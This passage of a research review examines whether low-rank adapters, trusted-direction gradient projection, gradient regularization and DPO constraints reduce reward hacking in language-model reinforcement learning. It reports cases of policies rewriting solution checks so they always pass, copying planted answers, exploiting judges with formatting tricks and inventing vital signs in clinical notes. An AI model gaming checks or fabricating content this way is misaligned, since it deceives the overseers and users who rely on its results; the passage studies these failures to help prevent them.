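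The same confound affects a rank comparison by the blogger kalomaze in *RL Learning with LoRA*. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained to put shuffled sentences back in order, and it learned more slowly at ranks 1 and 4 than at ranks 16 and 64. Reward had not levelled off after 100 steps even at rank 1, and kalomaze suspects that low-rank adapters may just take longer to reach peak performance, which fits the idea that low rank acts as a delay. But these runs used the α/√r rule. If the optimizer was Adam, the first step at rank 64 would have been eight times as large as at rank 1, which may explain part of the difference in speed.

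kalomaze had chosen this rule because, with α/r and a fixed α, the gradients were smaller at higher ranks and learning was slower. That seems to contradict Thinking Machines, who found no effect of rank on early learning. Adam rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients, so smaller gradients don't necessarily lead to smaller steps, but this doesn't fully explain why kalomaze saw slower learning.

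Adjusting the learning rate may not fully make up for a poorly chosen α. At rank 256, Biderman and colleagues found that an α of 512 worked much better than 256 or 32 at every learning rate they tried. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* recommends an α of 256√r, which is about 724 at rank 8, or 90.5 times the conventional value. Two rank-8 LoRA experiments with different α could therefore differ greatly in how fast the policy moves.

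An adapter's initialization can have a similar effect. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) links PiSSA's instability partly to the size of its starting matrices, which are scaled by the strength of the directions PiSSA takes from the original weights. OLoRA, a variant without this scaling, produced much less KL divergence between the policy that generated the responses and the updated policy, and partly prevented the collapse in reward.

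### Reward hacking with LoRA

Training against a reward with a known loophole tests more directly whether LoRA offers protection. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds such a test from an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the code that checks the solution, and it returns edited versions of both. It earns proxy reward if the check passes. Gold reward depends on whether the answer solves the original puzzle. The policy can therefore cheat by changing the target number or rewriting the check so that it always passes.

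Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Qwen2.5-7B, trained with rank-128 LoRA, rarely cheated at first. After reinforcement learning, it cheated in 96.3 percent of its answers, almost always by rewriting the check. Its proxy reward rose while its gold reward fell, so the LoRA policy had overoptimized.

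The experiment can't show whether LoRA made cheating more or less likely than full fine-tuning would have. All four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters used LoRA, and all four with 3 or 4 billion used full fine-tuning, so any difference between the methods could be due to size. Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, although it also used rank-128 LoRA. Qwen2.5-7B also did not start cheating when the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning. At this rank, cheating therefore depended heavily on the choice of model and data. Rank 128 is also high for LoRA, so the experiment can't show whether a much lower rank would have reduced cheating.

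In a student project at Stanford, *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?* (2026), Gernitis tested lower ranks. The project trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH using LoRA at five ranks and full fine-tuning, with three random seeds for each. Both methods had tuned learning rates, and LoRA's was three times higher. One reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. Another came from a model that scored every step of the reasoning without access to the correct answer. Because these scores were added together, a policy could increase its reward by writing more steps.

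| Rank | Final accuracy, correct-answer reward | Peak accuracy, step-by-step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 52.7% | 45.7% |
| 64 | 53.7% | 48.3% |
| 256 | 54.7% | 51.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 55.3% | 48.3% |

With the step-by-step reward, accuracy peaked between steps 20 and 40 and then fell to zero by steps 60 to 80, at every rank and with full fine-tuning. The policies filled the available space with reasoning and stopped giving answers. The collapse happened after only about 1,000 to 1,300 responses, despite a KL penalty, and rank 1 didn't delay it by much.

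This is probably the clearest evidence against relying on low rank, because it compares ranks under a reward that the policies actually exploited. The study is small, though, with one model and 100 test problems. Training also had a problem besides reward hacking. Adding up the step scores produced very large advantages early on, before the responses became long, which Gernitis compares to raising the learning rate about ninefold. An exploit that developed more gradually might have revealed a difference between ranks.

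### Whether LoRA improves the trade-off

Studies of forgetting offer better evidence for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics with supervised learning, using the best learning rate for each method. They measured forgetting with questions about science and common sense. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less. Since a model that changes less will forget less, they also compared each model's forgetting with its learning.

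| Training data | Best score, full fine-tuning | Best score, rank 256 | Better trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured code | 26.3% | 22.4% | LoRA, up to the scores it reached |
| Programming questions and answers | 49.7% | 49.8% | LoRA |
| Mathematical web pages | 29.3% | 20.3% | Similar at first, then full fine-tuning |
| Mathematics questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | Full fine-tuning |

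On code, LoRA did more than delay forgetting. When trained on unstructured code, it needed 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion, but it appeared to have forgotten less at that score. When trained on programming questions, LoRA at rank 256 learned as much as full fine-tuning and forgot much less. Two standard regularizers, weight decay and dropout, gave no such benefit. In mathematics, however, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting, so low rank doesn't reliably improve it. Biderman and colleagues describe rank as a "knob" for choosing between the two.

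Reinforcement learning may have less need for a limit on rank. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning at the same performance on a new task, even without a KL penalty. They also trained a small image classifier to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much of its ability to recognize clothing it lost. KL divergence from the original model on the digit task explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34 to 58 percent. In language models, KL divergence explained 71 percent of the variation.

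Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over the original model's outputs, whereas drift uses the reverse order. Drift explained 93 percent of the variation in forgetting in the small experiment. If the divergence determined forgetting exactly, LoRA could reduce forgetting only by reducing the divergence, so it would move a policy along the trade-off without improving the trade-off. But Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning, and all the updates they checked had full rank, so they could not test whether rank has an effect of its own.

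They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that training on a right-or-wrong reward leads to the policy closest to the original among all those that always earn the reward. Reinforcement learning with full-rank updates therefore already tends to limit drift somewhat. This tendency offers little protection from a flawed checker, because the closest policy keeps any exploits the original used, in the same proportion to correct answers.

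*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between KL and forgetting. The correlation across its models, methods and datasets was 0.52, so KL accounts for about 27 percent of the variation in forgetting. Rank could still matter in ways that KL doesn't capture.

Even if LoRA improves the trade-off, adding other methods can still help. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) added a regularizer to LoRA, using data that represented the model's earlier abilities. The combination balanced learning and forgetting better than LoRA alone. Sun and colleagues had also improved their LoRA results by adding a Jensen–Shannon penalty. A developer who drops all other regularization because LoRA provides some may therefore lose a benefit.

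### What a delay is worth

A delay can be useful even if low rank does nothing else. In the two-speed example, gold reward stays within 5 percent of its peak for about 17 steps in the fast run and 86 in the slow one. If the developer could measure gold reward only every 50 steps, the best measured checkpoint would score 0.98 in the fast run, at step 50, and 1.35 in the slow run, at step 150. Human evaluation is expensive, so this could be a large practical advantage.

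A developer could probably get the same advantage from full fine-tuning by lowering its learning rate. LoRA is still more convenient in some ways. Thinking Machines estimates that a LoRA training pass takes slightly more than two-thirds of the computation of a full fine-tuning pass, and in its reinforcement learning runs LoRA performed well over a wider range of learning rates. But the slow run takes five times as many steps to reach its peak, so it would need five times as many responses and, even with two-thirds of the computation per step, over three times as much computation for training.

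The delay helps only a developer who measures gold reward and stops in time. Proxy reward could keep rising well past step 136, so a developer who tracked only that would have no reason to stop there. Much of the delay would probably disappear if the developer followed the usual advice to train LoRA at ten times the learning rate of full fine-tuning, since the higher rate lets LoRA learn equally fast.

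## Restricting the direction or sharpness of updates instead of their rank

A policy that exploits its reward doesn't necessarily drift further than one that learns the task. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model on mathematics problems with a planted loophole and another on the same problems without it. KL divergence rose similarly in both runs, so it couldn't be used to tell which policy was hacking. A limit on drift would have held back both. Some researchers therefore restrict which changes training can make, either by fixing the directions of the update or by steering the policy away from sharp peaks in the reward.

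### How hacking runs change direction

Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits the change in a weight matrix into rank-1 pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

In each piece, v picks out a pattern in the layer's input, u is the direction the output moves when that pattern is present, and the singular value σ is the strength of the effect. According to *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, the strongest piece is nearly enough by itself to reproduce the gains in reasoning, and it follows an almost straight path during reinforcement learning.

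Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, tested whether hacking disturbs the model's stable learning path. They measured the cosine of the angle between the strongest output direction, u₁, at step 20 and at step 80, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In a clean run, the average cosine was about 0.8 for nearly every type of weight matrix. In a run that learned to hack, the average was about 0.2 lower, and the cosine fell below 0.1 in some layers. They conclude that hacking emerges when training leaves the stable path.

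Cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 correspond to angles of 37 and 53 degrees. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so on average even the hacking run kept much of its early direction. The extra rotation may also have little to do with hacking itself. The policy learned the exploit within about 50 steps of ordinary training, so steps 20 and 80 fall on either side of a large change in behaviour. The direction might rotate just as much if a policy learned a legitimate skill in that period, and a single clean run can't rule that out.

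### Projecting gradients onto trusted directions

Deng and colleagues turned this observation into a training method. They first take a small number of supervised steps on clean examples and apply SVD to the resulting weight changes. For each matrix, they keep the K strongest output directions as the columns of a matrix U. During reinforcement learning, they replace each gradient G with

U Λ Uᵀ G.

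Uᵀ measures how far the gradient points along each trusted direction, Λ weights those amounts in proportion to the singular values, and U turns the result back into a change in the layer's outputs. The projection discards any part of the gradient outside the trusted directions. Suppose a layer has four outputs, the trusted directions are the first two outputs, and their singular values are 3 and 1. The weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and a gradient column of (4, 4, 4, 4) becomes (3, 1, 0, 0).

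Under plain gradient descent, the total update has a rank of at most K, the same limit that LoRA imposes. But LoRA learns its output directions, the columns of B, during training. Trusted-direction projection is equivalent to freezing B at directions chosen in advance and training only A. Comparing the two methods at the same rank would therefore be a good way to separate the effect of direction from that of rank.

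The restriction leaves the input side free, so the policy can learn to produce a trusted change in new circumstances. With Adam, the actual step can also leave the trusted subspace, because Adam rescales each entry separately after the projection.

### The planted loophole

Deng and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems. Following Wang and colleagues, they added a loophole by starting each prompt with the correct answer, disguised as a problem ID. A policy could earn full proxy reward by copying the ID, and gold reward came from an evaluation without the loophole. All runs used a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The comparison included gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a related method that also favours flat regions of the objective.

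| Method | Peak gold reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| SAM | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Projection, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

In ordinary training, proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps, and gold reward had fallen to zero by the end of the second epoch. The weak KL penalty didn't prevent this overoptimization. With projection at rank 1, proxy reward had not reached that level after 400 steps. At ranks 5 and 10, it stayed below that level for about 200 steps.

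The batch settings imply about 256 problems per step, or 95 steps per epoch, so the two-epoch scores come from around step 190, just before the policies at ranks 5 and 10 began to hack. Their scores of 0.529 and 0.510 show that projection delayed hacking well beyond the point where ordinary training collapsed, but only the rank-1 policy went much longer without hacking.

The number of directions therefore mattered even when all of them came from clean data. Evidently, either the exploit didn't need directions outside the trusted ones, or the optimizer let the policy reach them. Rank 1 may only have delayed the exploit. When Wang and colleagues made their loophole harder to use, for example by writing 12 as 3×3+3, a 7-billion-parameter model took longer to exploit it, but every version ended with a reward close to the maximum.

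The best peak gold reward with projection was 0.541, only slightly above the 0.505 from ordinary training. If each score comes from all 1,498 held-out problems, its sampling error is about 0.013, and picking the highest point on a curve inflates the peak somewhat by chance. An ordinary run stopped at its peak would have been nearly as good, so the main benefit of projection was a much longer period in which to stop training.

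Deng and colleagues do not report drift, so it is unclear whether projection improved the frontier or only made the policy change more slowly. All methods used the same learning rate, but projection removes most of the gradient and the weights in Λ shrink the rest, so the policy would change more slowly under plain gradient descent. Adam would largely undo the shrinking.

### Random directions, LoRA and the starting score

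The experiment has no control with random directions, so the benefit could come from restricting the update to any K directions, trusted or not. Random restrictions can still leave room for learning. *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) reports that training a random 1 percent of a model's weights matched or exceeded full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, and that many different random selections worked. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses an adapter that passes its update through fixed random matrices and can have as few as one trainable number. A policy confined to random output directions might therefore also learn mathematics and resist the loophole equally well.

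One theoretical argument predicts that restricting the direction of updates would curb overoptimization. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) assumes that the hacking gradient, the part of the reward's gradient that better task performance doesn't explain, is equally likely to point in any direction. For a small update of fixed size, the largest possible gain from hacking then grows with the square root of the number of dimensions in which the update can move. Restricting the update to one fixed output direction in a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix leaves 2,048 of about 4.2 million dimensions, which would cut the largest possible gain by a factor of 45. Restricting it to ten fixed directions would cut the gain by a factor of 14.

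On that assumption, random directions block hacking as well as trusted ones do, and trusted directions help only by preserving more of the useful gradient. The assumption is doubtful for a loophole like the planted one. Copying an ID earns reward on every problem, so the gradient for this behaviour presumably points in much the same direction each time. Whether the restriction blocks hacking would then depend on whether the permitted directions include that one. A control run restricted to random directions could help decide between these accounts, provided that its learning rate made up for the smaller gradient. Otherwise the run might avoid hacking only because it learned nothing.

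The comparison also lacks LoRA at ranks 1, 5 and 10. If LoRA had resisted the loophole for as long as projection did, a developer would not need trusted directions. LoRA seems unlikely to have done so, because rank-1 LoRA collapsed almost as quickly as full fine-tuning in Gernitis's study, but that study used a smaller model and a different exploit.

Deng and colleagues also don't report the starting model's gold reward, so it is unclear how much the rank-1 projected policy learned. Its gold reward was almost flat, at 0.516 after one epoch and 0.514 after two. If the starting model scored 0.4, the policy had learned a good deal and kept it, but if the starting model scored 0.5, projection had mostly preserved what the model could already do. A policy that barely changes will never learn to hack, and its gold reward will stay where it began. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) documents such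 a case in coding tasks. Without regularization, the policy hacked in 49.8 percent of its answers under the training prompt. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hacking, but largely by preventing useful change, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

### What clean data costs

Trusted directions must be learned from examples that are free of the exploit, because directions learned from contaminated examples may include it. The researchers in this experiment had planted the loophole themselves, so they could easily leave it out. A developer who doesn't know what the loophole is has to check the examples some other way. Missing even a few contaminated examples could matter, since the few cheating examples in Khalifa and colleagues' training data determined whether one of their models learned to cheat.

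Good examples may not exist for tasks that are too hard for people or current models, which are also the tasks where reinforcement learning has the most to offer. A developer who does have clean problems with known answers could also use them to measure gold reward and stop an ordinary run at its peak. In this test, that would have given up at most 4 points.

It is also uncertain whether supervised steps identify the right directions. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, on which Deng and colleagues built, found the dominant direction and its straight path in reinforcement learning but not in supervised fine-tuning of the same models. Supervised fine-tuning changed the weights 10 to 100 times as much, and its gains depended on many more directions. The projected policies scored more than 0.5, which suggests that the supervised directions did no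 great harm. Deng and colleagues say they have had positive results from updating the trusted directions repeatedly during training, which might correct a poor initial choice.

### Looking for flat regions of the reward

Gradient regularization needs no clean examples and leaves every direction open. It makes training avoid places where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues maximize

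E[r] − γ‖∇E[r]‖²,

where ∇E[r] is the gradient of the expected proxy reward with respect to the weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To apply it, they compute the gradient, move the weights a tiny distance along it, and compute the gradient again on the same responses. The difference shows how quickly the gradient is changing. In their experiments on the MATH dataset, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is small beside the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

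Their argument for why flatness should help has three steps. First, penalizing the gradient leads training to flat maxima, where small changes in the weights hardly lower the proxy reward. Second, a policy at a flat maximum is less likely to produce pairs of similar responses with very different proxy rewards. Third, if gold reward changes only gradually between similar responses, every such pair reflects an error in the proxy, so a policy that produces fewer of them stays where the proxy is more accurate.

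The last step has a formula. Suppose the gold rewards of two similar responses differ by at most b, and call a pair of them "sharp" if their proxy rewards differ by more than a, where a is larger than b. If P is the probability that two sampled responses form a sharp pair, and s is the logistic function, which converts a difference in reward into a probability of preference, then

extra loss of the proxy ≥ 2(s(a) − s(b))² × P.

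The loss is the usual one for training reward models on preferences. If b is 0.5 and a is 2, people would prefer the better response at most 62 percent of the time, but the proxy predicts a preference of more than 88 percent. If a tenth of all pairs are sharp, the proxy's loss is at least 0.013 higher than the gold reward's. Removing the sharp pairs removes only this source of error.

The proof covers policies that choose from a continuous range of actions with normally distributed noise, but language models choose discrete tokens. Its assumption about gold reward also fits mathematics poorly, because changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also warn that a proxy might have flat maxima that are wrong, in which case their method could even cause reward hacking.

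### Gradient regularization against a KL penalty

The experimental results are stronger than the theory. Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on AlpacaFarm's general instructions and on GSM8K's word problems. For the word problems, the reward came from either a rule that checked the answer or a small language model used as a judge.

| Method | Instructions, 3B (win rate) | Rule, 0.5B (accuracy) | Judge, 0.5B (accuracy) | Judge, 1.5B (accuracy) |
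|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 26.3% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularization | 44.2% | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 52.8% | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 59.2% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularization, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy under the judge fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent. In the 0.5-billion-parameter runs, policies exploited the judge with excess brackets and invented formatting tags. A KL penalty prevented the collapse, and gradient regularization did better. The gradient's size also rose when reward hacking began, as the theory predicts.

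The size of the advantage on word problems is uncertain, because Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the strength of either penalty there and used a higher learning rate for gradient regularization. On AlpacaFarm, they tuned the settings for each method. They also repeated the whole process three times with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and gradient regularization beat the KL penalty by 1.6 to 3.2 points each time.

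All the AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping, so the method raised the best gold reward a developer could reach rather than just delaying its decline. The KL penalty also beat early stopping alone, by 8.6 points in the 3-billion-parameter model, contrary to Gao and colleagues' findings.

Periodically resetting the reference policy to the current one gives more direct evidence that the path of training can affect the result. If each round between resets reaches its optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by another factor of exp(r/β), so five rounds at β = 0.3 have the same optimum as a single run at β = 0.06. On a summarization task, the two approaches reached similar proxy rewards after about 1,200 steps, but the policy trained with resets had a clearly higher gold reward. Resets also gave a higher gold reward for a given drift than any strength of ordinary KL penalty that Ackermann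 and colleagues tried. They attribute this to flatness, because the gradient, the sharpness of the reward and the proxy's error all fell together in the later part of each round.

Gradient regularization did much worse against the planted loophole. After one epoch, gold reward was 0.39, compared with 0.190 for ordinary training, but after two epochs it was zero for both. SAM, which is mathematically a special case of gradient regularization, did slightly better at first and then also fell to zero. Deng and colleagues do not report trying different strengths of regularization, and Ackermann and colleagues needed to tune theirs for AlpacaFarm, so a better setting might have kept gold reward up for longer.

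Another explanation is the loophole itself. Tricking a judge with odd brackets may depend on precise details of a response, which would make it a sharp maximum. Copying the ID works on every problem, and a small change in the weights probably wouldn't stop a policy from doing it, so it could be the kind of flat but wrong maximum that Ackermann and colleagues warned about.

### A hack confined to one adapter

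Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* that a hack can fit in a small set of added weights, so keeping an update small may not prevent one. They gave Qwen3-8B two adapters of 28.3 million parameters each, about a third of a percent of the model, and trained it on the arithmetic puzzle with editable tests that Khalifa and colleagues built. When a monitor detected that a response had replaced the test with one that always passes, that response updated only one of the adapters. Other responses updated both.

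With both adapters active, the policy replaced the test in up to 38 percent of its responses. When the researchers removed the adapter that learned from the detected hacks, hacking of all kinds fell to 1.6 percent, below the starting model's 4.7 percent. The policy also solved 79 percent of puzzles in a version without the loophole, up from 60 percent. When both adapters learned from every response, removing one left hacking at about 22 percent, so the separation came from how the researchers assigned the updates.

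Each adapter adds 64 neurons to a layer, so it can directly change that layer's output in at most 64 directions. That is low compared with full fine-tuning, but it was enough for the hack. The adapters were not LoRA, which Ward and colleagues found less effective at keeping the hack separate. They suggest this is because two LoRA adapters on the same matrix add up to a single update, so both tend to learn similar things from the responses they share.

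## Whether limited capacity favours simple shortcuts

A tight limit on capacity might make some reward hacking worse, because a hack can fit in a small adapter. If training can make only a few changes to a policy, it may make the simplest ones that raise the reward, such as lengthening every answer, and leave out subtler changes that improve the answers. The main evidence for this comes from DPO and compares small models with large ones, so it is only indirect evidence about low rank.

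### Smaller models and longer answers

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same difference in implicit reward. They tried seven values of β for each and used GPT-4 to judge how often the policy's summaries beat the human-written ones.

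Under all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as drift increased. When a small β allowed a lot of drift, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter policies did best within the first 25 percent of an epoch (one pass through the data) and then got worse as drift kept growing. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to PPO runs also fit these win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of drift fit about equally well. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at picking the preferred response predicted the win rate, so a developer tracking only those two measures would have missed the peak.

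At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further than the larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less, and with IPO it hardly overoptimized at all.

To see how much the policies relied on length, Rafailov and colleagues fitted a regression to responses that each policy wrote for held-out prompts:

log(policy(y | x) / reference(y | x)) = γ × length of y + error.

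DPO's implicit reward is β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference model's. Length explained more of the variation in this reward for the smallest model than for the larger ones, and more at every model size when the KL budget was small. One hypothesis is that a policy with limited capacity, whether because the model is small or because it can't drift far from the reference model, extrapolates more strongly from simple features such as length.

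LoRA might count as limited capacity in both senses. *Low-rank finetuning for LLMs* (2024) found that KL divergence from the original model shrank as rank fell, and that full fine-tuning diverged much more than LoRA did at any rank. If the hypothesis extends to adapters, a low-rank policy would rely more on length.

The regression is weaker support for this than it may seem, because it measures the share of the variation that length explains, not the amount. For example, if length explained 60 percent of a variance of 1 in one hypothetical policy and 20 percent of a variance of 25 in another, it would account for a variance of 0.6 in the first and 5 in the second. A small KL budget could therefore make length a larger part of what the policy learns while adding fewer words to its answers. Overoptimization was worse at large KL budgets, where length explained a smaller share.

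Part of the correlation would also appear even if the policy had no preference for length. In responses sampled from the trained policy, the log ratio is positive on average at each token, so its sum tends to be larger in longer responses. This effect should grow with drift, so it may explain some of the difference between model sizes, since the smallest model drifted furthest. But it can't explain why length mattered more at small KL budgets.

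Length was only part of the problem. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to the loss, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still overoptimized, and at low drift it did worse than without the correction.

### Why policy size mattered less with PPO

Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of size with PPO, where gold reward peaked at almost the same drift for a larger policy. This is probably because PPO uses a separate reward model, which stays the same when the policy gets smaller. A DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model. In the PPO experiments, smaller reward models made gold reward peak earlier. The 1-billion-parameter DPO policy may therefore have overoptimized early mainly because it scored summaries inaccurately, rather than because it had limited room to change.

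If so, the consequences for LoRA depend on the algorithm. With PPO or GRPO, a low-rank adapter on the policy doesn't change the reward model's accuracy. With DPO, the adapter restricts the implicit reward along with the policy, which could make that reward a worse proxy.

Even with DPO, a small adapter on a large model differs from a small model. The adapter can use features the large model already has that track what makes a good summary, whereas a small model may not represent much well except length. The rank-1 results in *Structure Over Scale* show that low-rank training can teach more than simple shortcuts when the reward is mostly sound.

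### Responses that DPO leaves unconstrained

DPO has another weakness that capacity might affect. Its loss for a preference of response A over response B is

−log s(β × [log(policy(A)/policy(B)) − log(reference(A)/reference(B))]),

where s is the logistic function. The loss depends on the odds between A and B but not on the probability of any other response. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and the data say only that A is better than B. These two policies then have the same loss.

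| Policy | A | B | C | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly A | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.16 nats |
| Mostly C | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.72 nats |

Both policies make A four times as likely as B. If C is worthless, the policy that mostly gives C is terrible, but its loss is no higher than the other's. Changing β doesn't help, because β only alters how much the loss falls as the odds of A over B rise. A KL penalty on the policy's own responses would distinguish the two, because the policy that mostly gives C would be penalised for generating it so often. Among all policies with four-to-one odds of A over B, the one with the lowest drift is about (0.50, 0.12, 0.38), at 0.12 nats.

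Preference data compare only a few responses to each prompt, so almost every possible response is in C's position. Rafailov and colleagues prove that infinitely many policies can minimize the loss while assigning probability to responses outside the data. Training can also end at such a policy. When they trained a small recurrent network on a toy problem with a single preference between two sequences of actions, both sequences became less likely, and substantial probability moved to sequences that the data did not contain.

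Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, prove that a DPO policy's drift can be infinite when the data cover only some of the possible responses. Their remedy keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty on responses the policy generates during training. On the Reddit summaries, this gave a higher win rate and less drift than DPO. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also combines fixed preference pairs with a KL term on the policy's own responses. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, instead adjust β for each preference pair, which improved results on chatbot benchmarks. Their method still uses only the probabilities of the responses in the pairs, so it doesn't directly constrain a response like C.

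### What low rank does to this freedom

Limiting the rank of an update does not restrict the policy on a single prompt, because even a rank-1 update to the output layer can change the logits by any vector. Such an update can therefore produce either policy in the table.

Low rank doesn't affect which solution training finds in the simplest case either, where one layer produces the three logits. The gradient of the DPO loss raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. When A is four times as likely as B, the probabilities of A, B and C are about 0.57, 0.14 and 0.29, and the drift is 0.14 nats. Full fine-tuning and LoRA of any rank both reach this policy.

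Across many prompts, low rank does restrict the policy, because all the changes have to share a few directions, but the restricted policy can still be bad. Suppose that training can change only how strongly the policy favours long responses, and that A has 200 tokens, B has 100 and C has 400. Making A four times as likely as B then requires each extra 100 tokens to multiply a response's probability by four, so C becomes 16 times as likely as A. The result is about (0.06, 0.01, 0.93), with a drift of 0.80 nats. This is the only policy within the restriction that gives A four-to-one odds over B, and it is slightly worse than the "mostly C" policy. If training could change only how strongly the policy favours accurate responses, the same kind of restriction might have helped. LoRA learns its directions, so it isn't confined to length, but a strong length bias in the data could lead it to learn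 that direction.

A restricted policy can go wrong under DPO even when the preferences are correct and the reference policy covers every response. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, here called P, Q and R, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives P, Q and R probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

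Nearly all of the data compare P with R, and P usually wins. DPO therefore raises θ, which also makes Q, the best response, less likely. With β at 1 and a negligible number of other comparisons, θ ends at about 1. The probabilities are then 0.67 for P, 0.09 for Q and 0.24 for R, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. Reinforcement learning on the true reward would instead lower θ and improve the same one-parameter policy. The restriction therefore does harm only in combination with DPO's loss. Gopalan and colleagues correct the problem by adding variables to the loss, which gives DPO more freedom, and this version consistently beat ordinary DPO on language models.

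Shared parameters can also help DPO. Song and colleagues show that when the data contain only mediocre responses, a policy with suitable shared parameters can generalize to better responses outside the data. Without such sharing, DPO can raise the probability of bad responses outside the data. Whether a restriction makes DPO safer therefore depends on which unseen responses it causes training to favour.

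### Overoptimization with rank-8 DPO

One recent DPO experiment shows clear overoptimization at rank 8. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A larger Qwen model scored the notes for completeness and gave credit for documented vital signs, even when the policy had made them up. In one case the doctor had said only that the vital signs looked normal, and the note gave a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and three other readings.

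The researchers tried to repair the judge before training. They labelled eight notes from the untrained model with gold scores from GPT-5.6 Terra, and another model used these labels to rewrite the judge's instructions. They then trained the policy with DPO on pairs ranked by the revised judge. The adapters had rank 8 and changed only the attention layers. The table shows averages over three seeds.

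| DPO updates | Gold quality | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Completeness, original judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 0.830 |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.5% | 0.839 |
| 64 | 0.589 | 15.1% | 0.860 |
| 128 | 0.563 | 19.8% | 0.875 |

Completeness kept rising while gold quality fell. No problem had appeared after 32 updates, so an experiment that ended there could have made rank 8 look protective. The size of the effect is uncertain, since the 95 percent interval for the final fabrication rate runs from 5 to 42 percent, but gold quality ended below its starting level in all three seeds.

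Changing the labelled notes greatly reduced fabrication at the same rank. The researchers drew eight notes from a policy already trained against the flawed judge, favouring its rarer outputs. These notes exposed the invented vital signs, and the judge's rewritten instructions penalized them. After 128 updates against the revised judge, only 1.0 percent of notes had three or more invented vital signs, and gold quality was 0.658. A better reward prevented the overoptimization that had occurred despite restricting the rank to 8. The comparison can't show whether full fine-tuning would have fabricated more or less, because every policy had the same rank.

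Much of the other work on DPO with LoRA addresses different questions. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports more than 300 experiments with LoRA and QLoRA, a variant that uses less memory, but it mainly varied the dataset, the alignment method and the model.

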